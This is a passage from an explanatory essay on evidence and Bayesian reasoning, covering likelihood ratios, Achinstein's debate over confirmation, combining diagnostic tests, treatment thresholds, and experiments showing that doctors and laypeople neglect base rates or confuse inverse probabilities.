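The idea that likelihood ratios measure evidence is called the law of likelihood. The philosopher Ian Hacking formulated it in the 1960s, A. W. F. Edwards developed it, and Royall made it the basis of a theory of statistics. According to the law, data favour one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The ratio doesn't depend on base rates, so two doctors who disagree about how common TB is can still agree that the X-ray favours TB by 25.7 to 1.

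Under the law of likelihood, evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to another, so the choice of alternative matters. "No TB" covers people with healthy lungs as well as people with pneumonia or old scars, and the 2.85% false positive rate is an average over the mix of these people the researchers examined. Pneumonia also shows up on X-rays, so a positive X-ray may strongly favour TB over healthy lungs but hardly favour it over pneumonia.

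This is a practical case of a limitation that a critic raises in Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014). Royall generally applies the law of likelihood to simple hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to each possible result. "No TB" does so only once someone specifies which people without TB are being considered. A false positive rate measured in healthy volunteers can therefore exaggerate how strongly a positive result supports TB in clinic patients with coughs.

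### Raising a probability and making it high

In 1962, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew a related distinction between how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, which he called its firmness, and how much the evidence has raised that probability, which he called the increase in firmness. Philosophers now usually call these absolute and incremental confirmation. In the running example, the marker confirms the disease incrementally because it raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.89%. That is too low for absolute confirmation, which requires a probability above some threshold, usually at least 50%.

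When the only hypotheses are "disease" and "no disease", a result raises the probability of disease if and only if its likelihood ratio is above 1. The same results therefore count in favour of disease under both the law of likelihood and incremental confirmation. However, the degree of support can differ greatly between the two. For example, the X-ray has a likelihood ratio of 25.7 but raises the probability of TB by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

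Karl Popper used the roll of a die to argue that Carnap's theory was inconsistent. Learning that the result is even raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence supports "six" and undermines "not six", yet "not six" is still twice as probable. This is a contradiction only if "supports" means "makes probable". Similarly, a positive marker for a rare disease can raise the probability that a person has the disease while leaving it far more probable that they don't.

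Peter Achinstein, also a philosopher, denies that a fact is evidence for a claim just because it makes the claim more probable. Logins, in *Is an increase in probability always an increase in evidential support?*, describes Achinstein's best-known example, a lottery with 1,000 tickets in which John has 100 and Bill has one. Before the draw, all the other tickets are destroyed, which raises Bill's chance of winning from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 101. Achinstein finds it implausible to call this evidence that Bill won, since John has the other 100 remaining tickets. In the running example, a carrier's chance of disease rises by nearly the same amount as Bill's chance of winning.

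Achinstein holds that evidence must be a good reason to believe a hypothesis, and that a good reason to believe one hypothesis can't also be a good reason to believe an incompatible one. So evidence must make the hypothesis more probable than not. How much it raises the probability doesn't matter. Riding in a lift raises a person's risk of injury in a lift accident from zero to 1 in 6 million, but Achinstein denies that this is evidence of an injury, because 1 in 6 million is so low.

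By this standard, HLA-B27 can be evidence of ankylosing spondylitis in a patient whose symptoms had already raised the probability to around half, but not in a random carrier or a typical back pain patient. Its likelihood ratio is about the same for all three, though.

Carnap's defenders reply that "evidence" has two senses, and that Achinstein's objection applies only to the absolute one. Achinstein answers that salaries can also be high or can increase, but nobody thinks that "salary" therefore has two meanings. Logins accepts this answer and agrees that the destroyed tickets are not evidence that Bill won, but argues that the hypothesis "Bill won" still has more support than it had before. Achinstein seems to assume that a hypothesis can't become more supported without being supported. But it can, just as one child can be taller than another even if neither is tall.

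The lottery is also a weaker counterexample than it seems. John's chance of winning rose almost tenfold too, from 100 in 1,000 to 100 in 101, so he was 100 times as likely to win as Bill both before and after the tickets were destroyed. Under the law of likelihood, their destruction favours John and Bill equally over everybody else. It seems to favour John over Bill because John already had 100 tickets, which act as a base rate.

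*In Defense of Positive Relevance* (Kenna, 2011) distinguishes "some evidence" from "good evidence" and points out that the case for a hypothesis often builds gradually, so that results that at first give only some reason to believe it can eventually give good reason. Evidence against a theory can also be partial. An anomaly in Mercury's orbit reduced confidence in Newton's mechanics but was not enough to overturn it. Achinstein's use of "evidence" is probably closer to what patients understand by "evidence that you have the disease". But doctors often reach a diagnosis by combining several results that would not be enough alone, and they need a way to describe what each one contributes.

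### Adding a second marker

In the running example, 90 patients and 9,990 healthy people carry the marker. Suppose they all take a second test that detects every patient and is wrongly positive for 2% of healthy people, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 50. If the second test's errors are unrelated to the marker, 90 patients and about 200 healthy people will be positive on both. For someone with the marker, a positive second test raises the chance of disease from 0.9% to 31%. It multiplies the odds by 50, from 1:111 to 50:111.

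A third test of the same kind would reduce the 200 healthy people to about four and raise the probability to 96%. By Achinstein's standard, only the third result is evidence of disease, although the second test was just as accurate. Whether a result meets that standard depends on what is already known, so "evidence" is an awkward word for comparing tests.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, which are called weights of evidence. McKeigue, in *Quantifying predictive performance using the distributions of weight of evidence*, notes that codebreakers at Bletchley Park added such weights in 1941 to work out the rotor settings of German Enigma machines. With logarithms to base 2, the log prior odds in the running example are −10.0, the marker adds 3.2 and the second test adds 5.6. The total, −1.2, corresponds to the same 31% probability.

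This works only if the tests are conditionally independent. Among people with the disease, those who are positive on one test must be as likely as the rest to be positive on the other, and the same must hold among people without the disease. Otherwise, the calculation can be wrong even if the second test's published accuracy is correct. In the whole population, the second test gives 1,998 false positives, or 2% of 99,900 healthy people. The table shows how the result depends on how many of those 1,998 people also carry the marker.

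| Share of the second test's false positives who carry the marker | Healthy people positive on both | Patients positive on both | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 200 | 90 | 31% |
| 50% | 999 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 1,998 | 90 | 4.3% |

The second test has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every row. But the correct multiplier is its likelihood ratio among people who already have the marker, which falls from 50 to 10, then to 5.

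A second test that always agrees with the first adds no information. In a parallel example from Achinstein, *The New York Times* and then *The Washington Post* report that Bill Clinton owns 999 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery. Achinstein regards the second report as evidence that Clinton will win even if both newspapers are infallible, in which case it can't raise the probability further. He has defended this view against the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush. But as Kenna argues, a reader who knows that the first newspaper is infallible doesn't need the second, which is useful only to someone who doubts the first. Likewise, a second medical test helps only to the extent that it could expose an error in the first.

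### Why diabetes screening uses different tests

Screening for type 1 diabetes faces this problem. In this disease, the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin, and antibodies against parts of those cells usually appear in the blood before any symptoms. Bonifacio and Ziegler (2025), in *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection*, consider an antibody test with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. Among a million people, 4,000 of whom have the disease, the test would correctly flag 3,600 and wrongly flag 9,960, so only 27% of the positive results would be correct.

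If everyone who tested positive took an equally accurate and independent second test, 3,240 patients and about 100 people without the disease would test positive again, so 97% of people with two positive results would have the disease. Repeating the same test probably wouldn't achieve this. Bonifacio and Ziegler explain that false positives are likely to come from non-specific signals peculiar to one testing method, so the same blood could give a false positive twice. If half of the 9,960 people with false positives tested positive again, only 39% of people with two positive results would have the disease.

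Bonifacio and Ziegler therefore recommend what they call the 2 × 2 × 2 rule. A child must have at least two of the four main types of antibody, confirmed by two different testing methods and again in a second blood sample. The second method guards against signals that only the first produces, and the second sample guards against mistakes in handling the first.

Requiring two types of antibody deals with a different problem, which is that one of the four types also occurs in thyroid and nerve diseases. Two methods could both correctly detect that antibody in a child who has one of those diseases but is not developing diabetes. Researchers followed more than 13,000 children from infancy in Germany, Finland and the United States, and nearly all those with two or more types of antibody developed diabetes by adulthood.

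Using the full rule, Bonifacio and Ziegler's group diagnosed early-stage diabetes in 569 of 203,354 Bavarian children, or 0.28%. Other researchers have questioned whether the second method is necessary, but Bonifacio and Ziegler still consider it important while the disease is so rare among the children tested.

Requiring several positive results lowers sensitivity. If two independent tests each detect 90% of patients, only 81% will be positive on both. Accepting a positive result on either of two markers raises it. Few people who develop type 1 diabetes have a parent, sibling or child with it, so family history alone has low sensitivity. Selecting children who have either an affected relative or a polygenic score in the top tenth would find far more of those who will develop the disease, and antibody tests could then remove many of the false positives.

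### When to treat and when to test again

Bonifacio and Ziegler accept lower sensitivity because treatment for early-stage diabetes can wait. For a severe and highly contagious disease, they would accept more false positives so that doctors could act quickly. The probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile depends on how much it helps people who have the disease and how much it harms people who don't.

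Let B be the net benefit of treating someone with the disease, H the net harm of treating someone without it, and p the probability of disease. Treatment does more good than harm on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > H / (H + B)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this formula for the treatment threshold in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment and H is the harm. If the benefit is 50 times the harm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A carrier in the running example, with a 0.9% chance of disease, should therefore go untreated, while someone who is also positive on the second test, with a 31% chance, should be treated.

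The same reasoning applies to further tests, which usually do much less harm than treatment. For a person with a positive chest X-ray and a 0.24% chance of TB, treatment would be worthwhile only if its benefit were more than about 418 times its harm. But suppose a follow-up test would find almost every case, and its harm to a healthy person is a thousandth of the benefit of finding a case. The test is then worthwhile for anyone whose chance of TB is above 0.1%, including this person.

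A test is worth doing only if its result could change the decision. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) therefore uses two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower threshold, because even a positive result would leave it too low for treatment. They should treat without testing if it is above the upper threshold, because even a negative result would leave it high enough for treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for both. They amount to dividing the odds at the treatment threshold by the test's likelihood ratio for a positive result to get the odds at the lower threshold, and by its likelihood ratio for a negative result to get the odds at the upper one.

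The marker in the running example changes the odds ninefold either way. If the treatment threshold is odds of 1 to 50, the lower threshold is 1 to 450, or 0.22%, and the upper one is 9 to 50, or 15%. The population's base rate of 0.1% is below this range, so looking for the marker in everyone is pointless if the only choice afterwards is whether to treat. It could still be useful for deciding who should take a second test. These thresholds leave out the cost and harm of the test itself, which would narrow the range.

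**Future events.** Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against using the formula when the "disease" is the same event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as another blood clot. This would count the probability of the event twice, as the probability of disease and as part of the benefit of treatment. In such cases, they divide the harm of treatment by the proportion of events it prevents.

The statin studies, for example, assumed that people take a statin if their ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 10%, and that the drug cuts this risk by one-fifth. At a 10% risk, a statin therefore lowers it by two percentage points. The threshold is right if taking the drug for ten years is as bad as a 2% chance of a heart attack or stroke. If it is only as bad as a 0.5% chance, the threshold should be 2.5%, and many more people should take statins.

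Doctors tend to want much more certainty before treating than the formula requires. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies in which health professionals gave the probability of TB at which they would start treatment. The average was 52.5% among 28 professionals in Rwanda, while the threshold calculated from published risks was 2.7%. Among 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the average was 25% and the calculated threshold was 5.9%. A threshold of 52.5% makes sense only if treating someone without TB does slightly more harm than treating someone with TB does good. A threshold of 2.7% corresponds to a benefit about 36 times the harm.

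A low threshold doesn't mean that most treated patients are healthy. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* makes this point about a 12% threshold calculated for Rwanda, which also allowed for doctors' regret. Most patients have a probability well above or well below the threshold, so few of those treated are close to it. A high threshold can also be reasonable. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, panels put the threshold for treating rifampicin-resistant TB at about 50%. The alternative was the treatment for ordinary TB, so a wrong choice in either direction could harm patients.

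Doctors adjust their thresholds to the patient's condition. In a study of hypothetical patients with HIV, the threshold for treating possible TB was about 80% for stable hospital patients and 3.4% for unstable ones. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors also give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to one caused by untreated TB. In Rwanda, the professionals' own risk estimates gave a calculated threshold of 2.8%, almost the same as the published figures did, so misjudging the risks doesn't seem to explain the gap. The gap arose when they combined those estimates into a single threshold.

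## What people answer when asked for the posterior

A treatment threshold is useful only to someone who can estimate the posterior probability. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people do this by telling them a base rate and the accuracy of some evidence, usually as percentages, and asking for the posterior. Most people answer wrongly, and many give the same wrong answer, which suggests how they got it.

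### Lawyers and engineers

The psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) warned about the problem well before the experiments began. Their paper, *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, discussed the tests that clinical psychologists used to classify patients. They had noticed that their colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy. They argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rates alone. The marker in the running example fails this standard, since declaring everyone healthy would be right more often. Psychologists could seldom check whether a real test met the standard, because the literature almost never gave base rates.

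Kahneman and Tversky reported the first controlled experiments in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One man, Jack, was 45, took no interest in politics, and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

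Nobody knows exactly how strongly such a description favours engineers over lawyers, but the experiment didn't depend on knowing this, because the likelihood ratio was the same for both groups. The posterior odds should therefore have differed between the groups by the ratio of the prior odds, which is (70/30) / (30/70), or 5.44. If the group with few engineers gave a description a 50% chance of belonging to an engineer, the other group should have given it about 84%. The groups' actual average answers were 50% and 55%.

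Kahneman and Tversky designed one description, of a man called Dick, to give no clue about his job. It said he was 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with colleagues. The correct answers were therefore 30% in one group and 70% in the other, but the median answer was 50% in both. When people received no description, they answered 30% and 70%. They evidently understood the base rate but stopped using it when given an uninformative description.

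### Doctors and positive tests

In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if nothing is known about their symptoms. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a 2015 review, treats this as one of the classic problems in the field. The figures are the same as in the *Car Talk* puzzle, and the answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 participants gave it.

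Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the question at a single hospital more than three decades later (*Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, 2014). Of 61 people, 14 gave the correct answer and 27 answered 95%.

How people arrive at 95% can't be determined from their answers alone. Someone who ignored the base rate and assumed that the test detects every patient would weigh 100% against 5% and get 95%. Someone could also get 95% by taking the 5% to be the share of positive results that are false, either because they misread the term "false positive rate" or because they committed the inverse fallacy.

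Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, considered a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy of a woman's breast mass. Before the mammogram, the doctor thinks there is a 1% chance that the mass is malignant. Eddy took the accuracy figures from a study in which mammography correctly classified 79.2% of 475 malignant masses and 90.4% of 1,105 benign ones. With these figures, a positive mammogram raises the chance of cancer to just under 8%. When Eddy informally put the problem to doctors, about 95 out of 100 estimated the chance at around 75%.

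When Eddy asked those who had gone wrong how they had reasoned, they usually said they had assumed that the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray was about the same as the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer. This is unusually direct evidence of the inverse fallacy. However, people's explanations of their own reasoning can be wrong, and an informal survey doesn't show how common the error is among doctors.

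Later researchers found more varied answers. A lecture slide from UC San Diego describes a similar problem about mammograms that researchers gave to 24 German doctors. The base rate was 0.8%, the sensitivity was 90% and the false positive rate was 7%, so the correct answer is about 9%. Eight doctors answered 10% or less, eight answered between 50% and 80%, and eight answered 90%.

### Cabs and suicide rates

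The best-known problem of this kind concerns a cab accident. Kahneman and Tversky devised it, and Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, tested it and dozens of variations, mostly on applicants taking the Hebrew University's entrance exams. In a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. A witness says it was green. The court tests the witness in similar light and finds that they identify each colour correctly 80% of the time. Participants then estimate the probability that the cab was green.

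Out of 100 such accidents, 15 would involve green cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them green. The other 85 would involve blue cabs, and the witness would call 17 of those green. So when the witness says the cab is green, it is green in 12 of 29 cases, or 41%. Bar-Hillel gave the problem to 52 people. Their median answer was 80%, and 36% of them gave exactly that figure. Only about 10% came close to 41%. Kahneman and Tversky, and Lyon and Slovic, had given almost the same problem to another 95 people. Across all three studies, 80% was both the median and the most common answer.

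The answer hardly depends on how the problem is worded. Researchers put the witness's accuracy before the base rate, swapped the colours, asked for the chance that the witness was wrong, and replaced the numbers with phrases such as "most of the cabs". They also changed the base rate to 60% and to 50%. About 350 people answered one of these versions, and their most common answer always matched the accuracy of the witness. (Some psychologists and philosophers defend 80% as a reasonable answer, because it is debatable whether the city's cabs supply the right base rate.)

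Another of Bar-Hillel's problems is about a risk factor. In a fictional study of people aged 25 to 35, the suicide rate is three times as high for single people as for married people. A fifth of the age group is single, and the rest are married. How many of every 100 people who died by suicide were single?

Being single is a risk factor here, with a relative risk of 3. For every 100 people in the population, the 20 single people contribute 20 × 3 = 60 units of risk and the 80 married people contribute 80. Single people account for 60 of the 140 units, so about 43 of every 100 people with the outcome would have been single. Of the 37 people who answered, 16 said 75, which would be correct if half the population were single. Only six gave an answer between 30 and 50.

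Most experiments ask how likely a person with the evidence is to have the condition. The suicide problem asks what share of the cases have the risk factor, and people make mistakes on this question too. If a factor triples the risk of a disease and a fifth of the population has it, fewer than half of patients have it, but someone who hears that the factor triples the risk may assume that most do.

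Bar-Hillel gave 14 variations of the problem to about 600 people. In some, the risk factor was a history of depression or the outcome was dropping out of medical school. The most common answer was 75 in every version with a relative risk of 3, and 90 in the version with a relative risk of 9. Careless reading doesn't explain these answers. The answer 75 would be correct if "three times the percentage" meant "three times the number", but people gave similar answers when Bar-Hillel stated the percentages explicitly.

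### Telling the two errors apart

An answer of 80% to the cab problem could come from either the inverse fallacy or base-rate neglect, because the witness's two percentages (80% and 20%) add up to 100%, as they do in the running example. To tell the two errors apart, researchers need problems where each leads to a different answer.

| Problem | Correct answer | Ignoring the base rate | Inverse fallacy | Common answer |
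|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cab | 41% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mammogram | 7.8% | 89% | 80% | about 75% |
| Suicide, with rates of 15% and 5% | 43% | 75% | 15% | 75% |

Mandel reports that most of Eddy's doctors gave answers between 70% and 80% to the mammogram problem, and concludes that the inverse fallacy fits these answers better than base-rate neglect does. But 80% is close to the 89% that ignoring the base rate would give, and a doctor who gave the base rate a little weight could also answer below 80%.

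Answers to the suicide problem, however, do not fit the inverse fallacy. In one variation, Bar-Hillel replaced the three-to-one ratio with invented rates, in which suicide accounted for 15% of deaths among single people and 5% among married people. People committing the inverse fallacy would have answered 15. Most still answered 75, which is 15 / (15 + 5), so they had compared the two rates and left out the sizes of the two groups. The wording may have helped them avoid the fallacy, because people asked to divide 100 cases between two groups are likely to compare the groups.

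Villejoubert and Mandel (2002), in *The inverse fallacy*, used a sharper test. They gave 45 people a series of problems and asked each time for the probability that the hypothesis was true given the evidence and the probability that it was false given the same evidence. These two posteriors must add up to 100%, but the two likelihoods need not. In the mammogram problem, someone who ignores the base rate should answer 89% for cancer and 11% for no cancer, which add up to 100%, while someone who commits the inverse fallacy on both questions should answer 80% and 9.6%, which add up to 89.6%.

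Villejoubert and Mandel found that the gap between the likelihoods' sum and 100% predicted how far people's two answers were from adding up to 100%. It also predicted how far the answers departed from Bayes' theorem. Base-rate neglect alone doesn't explain why the two answers don't add up to 100%.

Problems with equal base rates can distinguish the inverse fallacy from base-rate neglect, because ignoring equal base rates doesn't change the answer. Suppose the evidence occurs in 80% of cases under one hypothesis and 40% under the other. The correct posterior for the first hypothesis is 80 / (80 + 40), or 67%, and someone who ignores the base rates will also get 67%. Someone who commits the inverse fallacy will mistake the likelihood for the posterior and answer 80%. Mandel reports that people do make this kind of error when base rates are equal.

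In all these experiments the researchers supplied the numbers, so people might have repeated a figure from the question. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993) describes a study that avoided this by having people estimate all the probabilities themselves, including the base rates. Probabilities such as P(shy | anxious) and P(anxious | shy) can be equal only if the two traits are equally common or nobody has both. Participants treated such pairs as equal even when they estimated that one trait was more common than the other.

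People therefore make both errors, and the problem affects which one they make. The inverse fallacy explains their answers better when a problem states one prominent likelihood and asks about a single case. When a problem invites people to compare two groups, they are more likely to do so and forget that the groups differ in size.

### Why people leave out the base rate

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge probability by representativeness, meaning how closely a case resembles the typical member of a group. Their main evidence came from a study that described a student called Tom W. as intelligent, orderly and uncreative, with little sympathy for other people. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled their typical student. Another group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

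The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The likelihood ranking had a correlation of −0.65 with a third group's estimates of how many students each field had. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, which people estimated had about three times as many students. The description of Tom supposedly came from personality tests, and the psychology students expected predictions from such tests to be right only 23% of the time.

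Representativeness fits the inverse fallacy well, because judging how typical a description is of engineers is close to judging P(description | engineer). But it can't be the whole explanation, because, as Bar-Hillel points out, people ignore the base rate in the cab problem even though nobody has a stereotype of a green cab.

Nisbett, Borgida and colleagues proposed that people neglect base rates because these are abstract, while information about an individual case is vivid. This could explain why people give the witness more weight than the base rate in the cab problem. It doesn't explain why they neglect the base rate in the suicide problem, where both pieces of information are statistics about groups.

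Bar-Hillel proposes that people rank information by how relevant it seems and base their answer on the most relevant item, combining two items only when both seem equally relevant. In an experiment by Lyon and Slovic, people chose between three arguments about the cab problem: that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, and, correctly, that both did. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered.

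People can combine two uncertain pieces of information when the two are alike. In another version of the cab problem, one witness who was right 80% of the time said the cab was green, and another who was right 70% of the time said it was blue. Taken separately, the two reports suggest chances of 80% and 30% that the cab was green. Of 27 people, 14 answered 55%, halfway between the two, and all but one of the rest answered between 50% and 60%. These answers took both witnesses into account but were still too high, because the correct answer is about 23% once the base rate is included.

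Bar-Hillel suggests that people find a statistic more relevant when it seems causally connected to the outcome. To test this, she kept the numbers from the cab problem and changed the story. A pumping station has two motors, and the first has caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time identifies the second motor as the cause. In this version, the base rate suggests that the first motor is in worse condition, and people did take the base rate into account. The median estimate from 39 people was a 40% chance that the second motor was responsible, close to the correct 41%.

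Making the evidence less specific had a similar effect. In another version, nobody saw the colour of the cab, but the injured pedestrian remembered hearing an intercom, which 80% of green cabs and 20% of blue cabs had. The median answer among 35 people was 48%.

These two results look better than the full set. Bar-Hillel ran seven problems like this with 220 people. The medians ranged from 38% to 75%, with an overall median of 60%. The most common answer was still 80%, though only 44 people gave it. A median near 41% doesn't show that people reasoned correctly, because it can be the middle of widely scattered guesses. Changing the story clearly made people use the base rate more, but didn't teach them to use it correctly. Bar-Hillel also never asked participants how relevant they found each item, and acknowledges that the study offers no theory of what makes information seem relevant.

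People can also see a causal connection where none exists. Bar-Hillel told 59 people that 80% of adults remember dreaming and 20% don't, and that in close to 70% of married couples both partners are in the same category. Bar-Hillel then asked how likely it is that a husband doesn't remember dreaming if his wife doesn't. Couples who had married at random would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so knowing the wife's category is almost no help in predicting her husband's. The correct answer is about 20%, but most people based their answers on the 70% figure, apparently because they took it as a sign that similar people marry each other.

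**Substitution.** A simpler explanation is that people find the posterior hard to work out and instead give a number that seems to answer the question. The sensitivity is an obvious choice because it is a percentage that involves both the disease and the positive result. In 1973, Hammerton gave people a similar problem without a base rate, and they showed no sign of noticing that it was missing, as one would expect if they never intended to use a base rate. Mistaking the question for one about the strength of the evidence would also be a form of substitution.

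Substitution can also produce an answer that is too low. Bar-Hillel described ten urns, eight with 75% blue beads and two with 75% red beads. Someone picks an urn at random and draws three blue beads and one red one. The probability that the urn is mostly blue is 97%, but the most common answer was 75%. It was also 75% when only five of the ten urns were mostly blue and the correct answer was 90%. Substitution doesn't explain why people pick one number over another. Similarity and perceived relevance may both affect the choice, so these explanations are partly compatible.

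### Whether people notice the base rate

People might ignore the base rate because they hardly read it. In *Effect of hit rate and cognitive style on Bayesian reasoning*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 52 Chinese students as they solved a breast cancer problem. The base rate was 1% and the false positive rate was 9.5%. The sensitivity, which they call the hit rate, was 80%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

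The students looked longest at the sentence with the sensitivity, then the one with the false positive rate, then the one with the base rate. In each of the six groups, they spent 1.4 to 2.1 times as long on the sensitivity as on the base rate, although the two sentences took up equal areas of the screen. But they looked at the base rate for 6 to 11 seconds on average, which is ample time to read a short sentence.

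Yin and colleagues accept that looking at a number doesn't show that someone used it. They suggest that people may look longer at the sensitivity because it is worded most like the question, which would also make it easy to mistake for the answer. The experiment used a single problem and only about nine students per group, so its finer comparisons between types of student are unreliable.

Base rates can affect even people who are trying to ignore them. In *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 45 students problems such as one about a strong man from a group of 995 IT engineers and 5 boxers. On some problems the students had to answer from their beliefs about the two professions, and on others from the statistics. The researchers scored the estimates from 0 to 100, with higher scores for following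 the instruction. The average score was 83 when the stereotype and the base rate agreed and 61 when they conflicted, and conflict lowered scores under both instructions.

A second experiment, with 41 students and groups of about 700 and 300, found a smaller difference, 67 versus 57. So "neglect" usually means giving the base rate too little weight, as in the lawyer-engineer study, where the difference between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant. However, these students were judging people from stereotypes and might weight a disease's base rate differently.

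### Recent tests of clinicians

Medical training doesn't seem to prevent these errors. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, a 2023 survey, cites earlier research in which clinicians gave the correct predictive value only about 10% of the time when they received the information as conditional percentages. They often gave the sensitivity instead.

In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight problems to 30 doctors from two German hospitals and 56 psychology and medical students. Each problem stated the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity of a test as percentages, which most people find harder than counts of patients. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants answered wrongly. Twenty-eight of the 30 doctors got the wrong answer to the hardest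 problem, which was about a PCR test for covid-19.

For the first four problems, participants had to write a number, and Hefter and colleagues accepted only the exact result of Bayes' theorem, allowing for rounding. A doctor who estimated 10% when the answer was 8% would have been marked wrong, although this error would rarely matter to a patient. The other four problems were multiple choice, which removes this difficulty. Guessing among the four options would give 25% correct answers, and participants averaged 26%. On the breast cancer problem, only about 17% chose the correct option, so at least one wrong option must have been more popular.

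Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 4. Hefter and colleagues counted the rating as positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, then averaged these scores. A doctor who is wrong but unsure therefore scores close to zero, while one who is wrong and certain scores −4.

| Group | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 56 | −0.83 |
| All doctors | 30 | −0.55 |
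| Residents (doctors still in training) | 11 | −1.24 |
| Specialists and senior doctors | 19 | −0.15 |

The difference between doctors and students was not statistically significant, but specialists and senior doctors scored significantly better than residents. The study had only 11 residents, so the size of that second difference is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations) to a very large effect (1.55). Hefter and colleagues suggest that years of seeing test results turn out right or wrong may teach doctors about base rates. Doctors who are better at this kind of reasoning may also be more likely to become specialists.

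A larger study, *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (Parisien, Drost and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 142 surgeons and found that their scores on eight scenarios were unrelated to their years in practice. But 69% had been in practice for more than 15 years and few were near the start of their careers, so the study could have missed an early improvement.

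In one scenario, a patient has hurt their wrist in a fall, and the surgeon estimates a 5% chance that the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, is fractured. A CT scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity then shows a possible fracture. Among 100 such patients, the scan would detect a fracture in about 4 and give a false positive in about 24, so a patient with a positive scan has about a 15% chance of a fracture. Only 16 of the 142 surgeons (11%) chose this answer. Another 35% chose to trust the scan over their own impression or to rely on it more.

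Parisien and colleagues attribute the 35% to base-rate neglect, which seems fair. The most popular answer, chosen by 54%, was that a positive scan makes a fracture more probable but not certain. This is true, so not all of the 89% outside the 11% were wrong. The surgeons who chose it might have put the chance at 15% or at 70%, so asking for a number would have revealed more.

In another scenario, a surgeon is 99% sure that bone in an open fracture has died, but a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity comes back negative. The negative result divides the odds by 19, from 99:1 to about 5:1, so the chance that the bone is dead is still 84%. Only 28% of the surgeons called this probability high, while half called it moderate and 23% called it low or unlikely. When the base rate is high, neglecting it can lead doctors to dismiss a condition that is probably present.

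The surgeons belonged to an international research group, and three quarters taught, so Parisien and colleagues suspect that the average surgeon would do worse.

### Starting from the wrong base rate

Experiments usually give doctors the base rate, but in a clinic doctors have to estimate it. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) reports the estimates of 414 family physicians in Istanbul. Before any test, their median estimate of the probability that the patient described had breast cancer was 10%, compared with 0.2% in the published evidence. Their median estimates were also too high for cervical cancer (5%, compared with 0.01%) and colorectal cancer (5%, compared with 0.06%). In an earlier study, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants also overestimated the probability of disease both before and after testing (*Accuracy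 of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, 2021).

A doctor whose estimate of the base rate is this far off can apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still be badly wrong. In Mandel's version of the problem, a positive mammogram has a likelihood ratio of about 8.3. A result that strong raises a 10% probability of cancer to 48%, but a 0.2% probability to only 1.6%. Teaching doctors to use base rates would not correct this error unless they also learned what the base rates are.

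Mandel's broader criticism of the standard problems is that researchers rarely ask people what they believed before they saw the evidence, and assume that it matched the stated base rate. The problems therefore test how well people combine statistics rather than how they change their minds when they learn something new.

Williams and Mandel tried a different method in 2007. They showed people 20 patients one at a time, revealing whether each patient carried a virus and had an illness. Participants then judged how likely a carrier was to be ill. They did this for 28 sets of patients, in which the correct answer ranged from 0% to 100%. People overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones.

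Participants also rated how important each kind of patient was to their judgment. Only carriers of the virus, ill or healthy, matter for this question, but participants gave some weight to patients without it. So they had trouble keeping to the right denominator even when there were no percentages to confuse.

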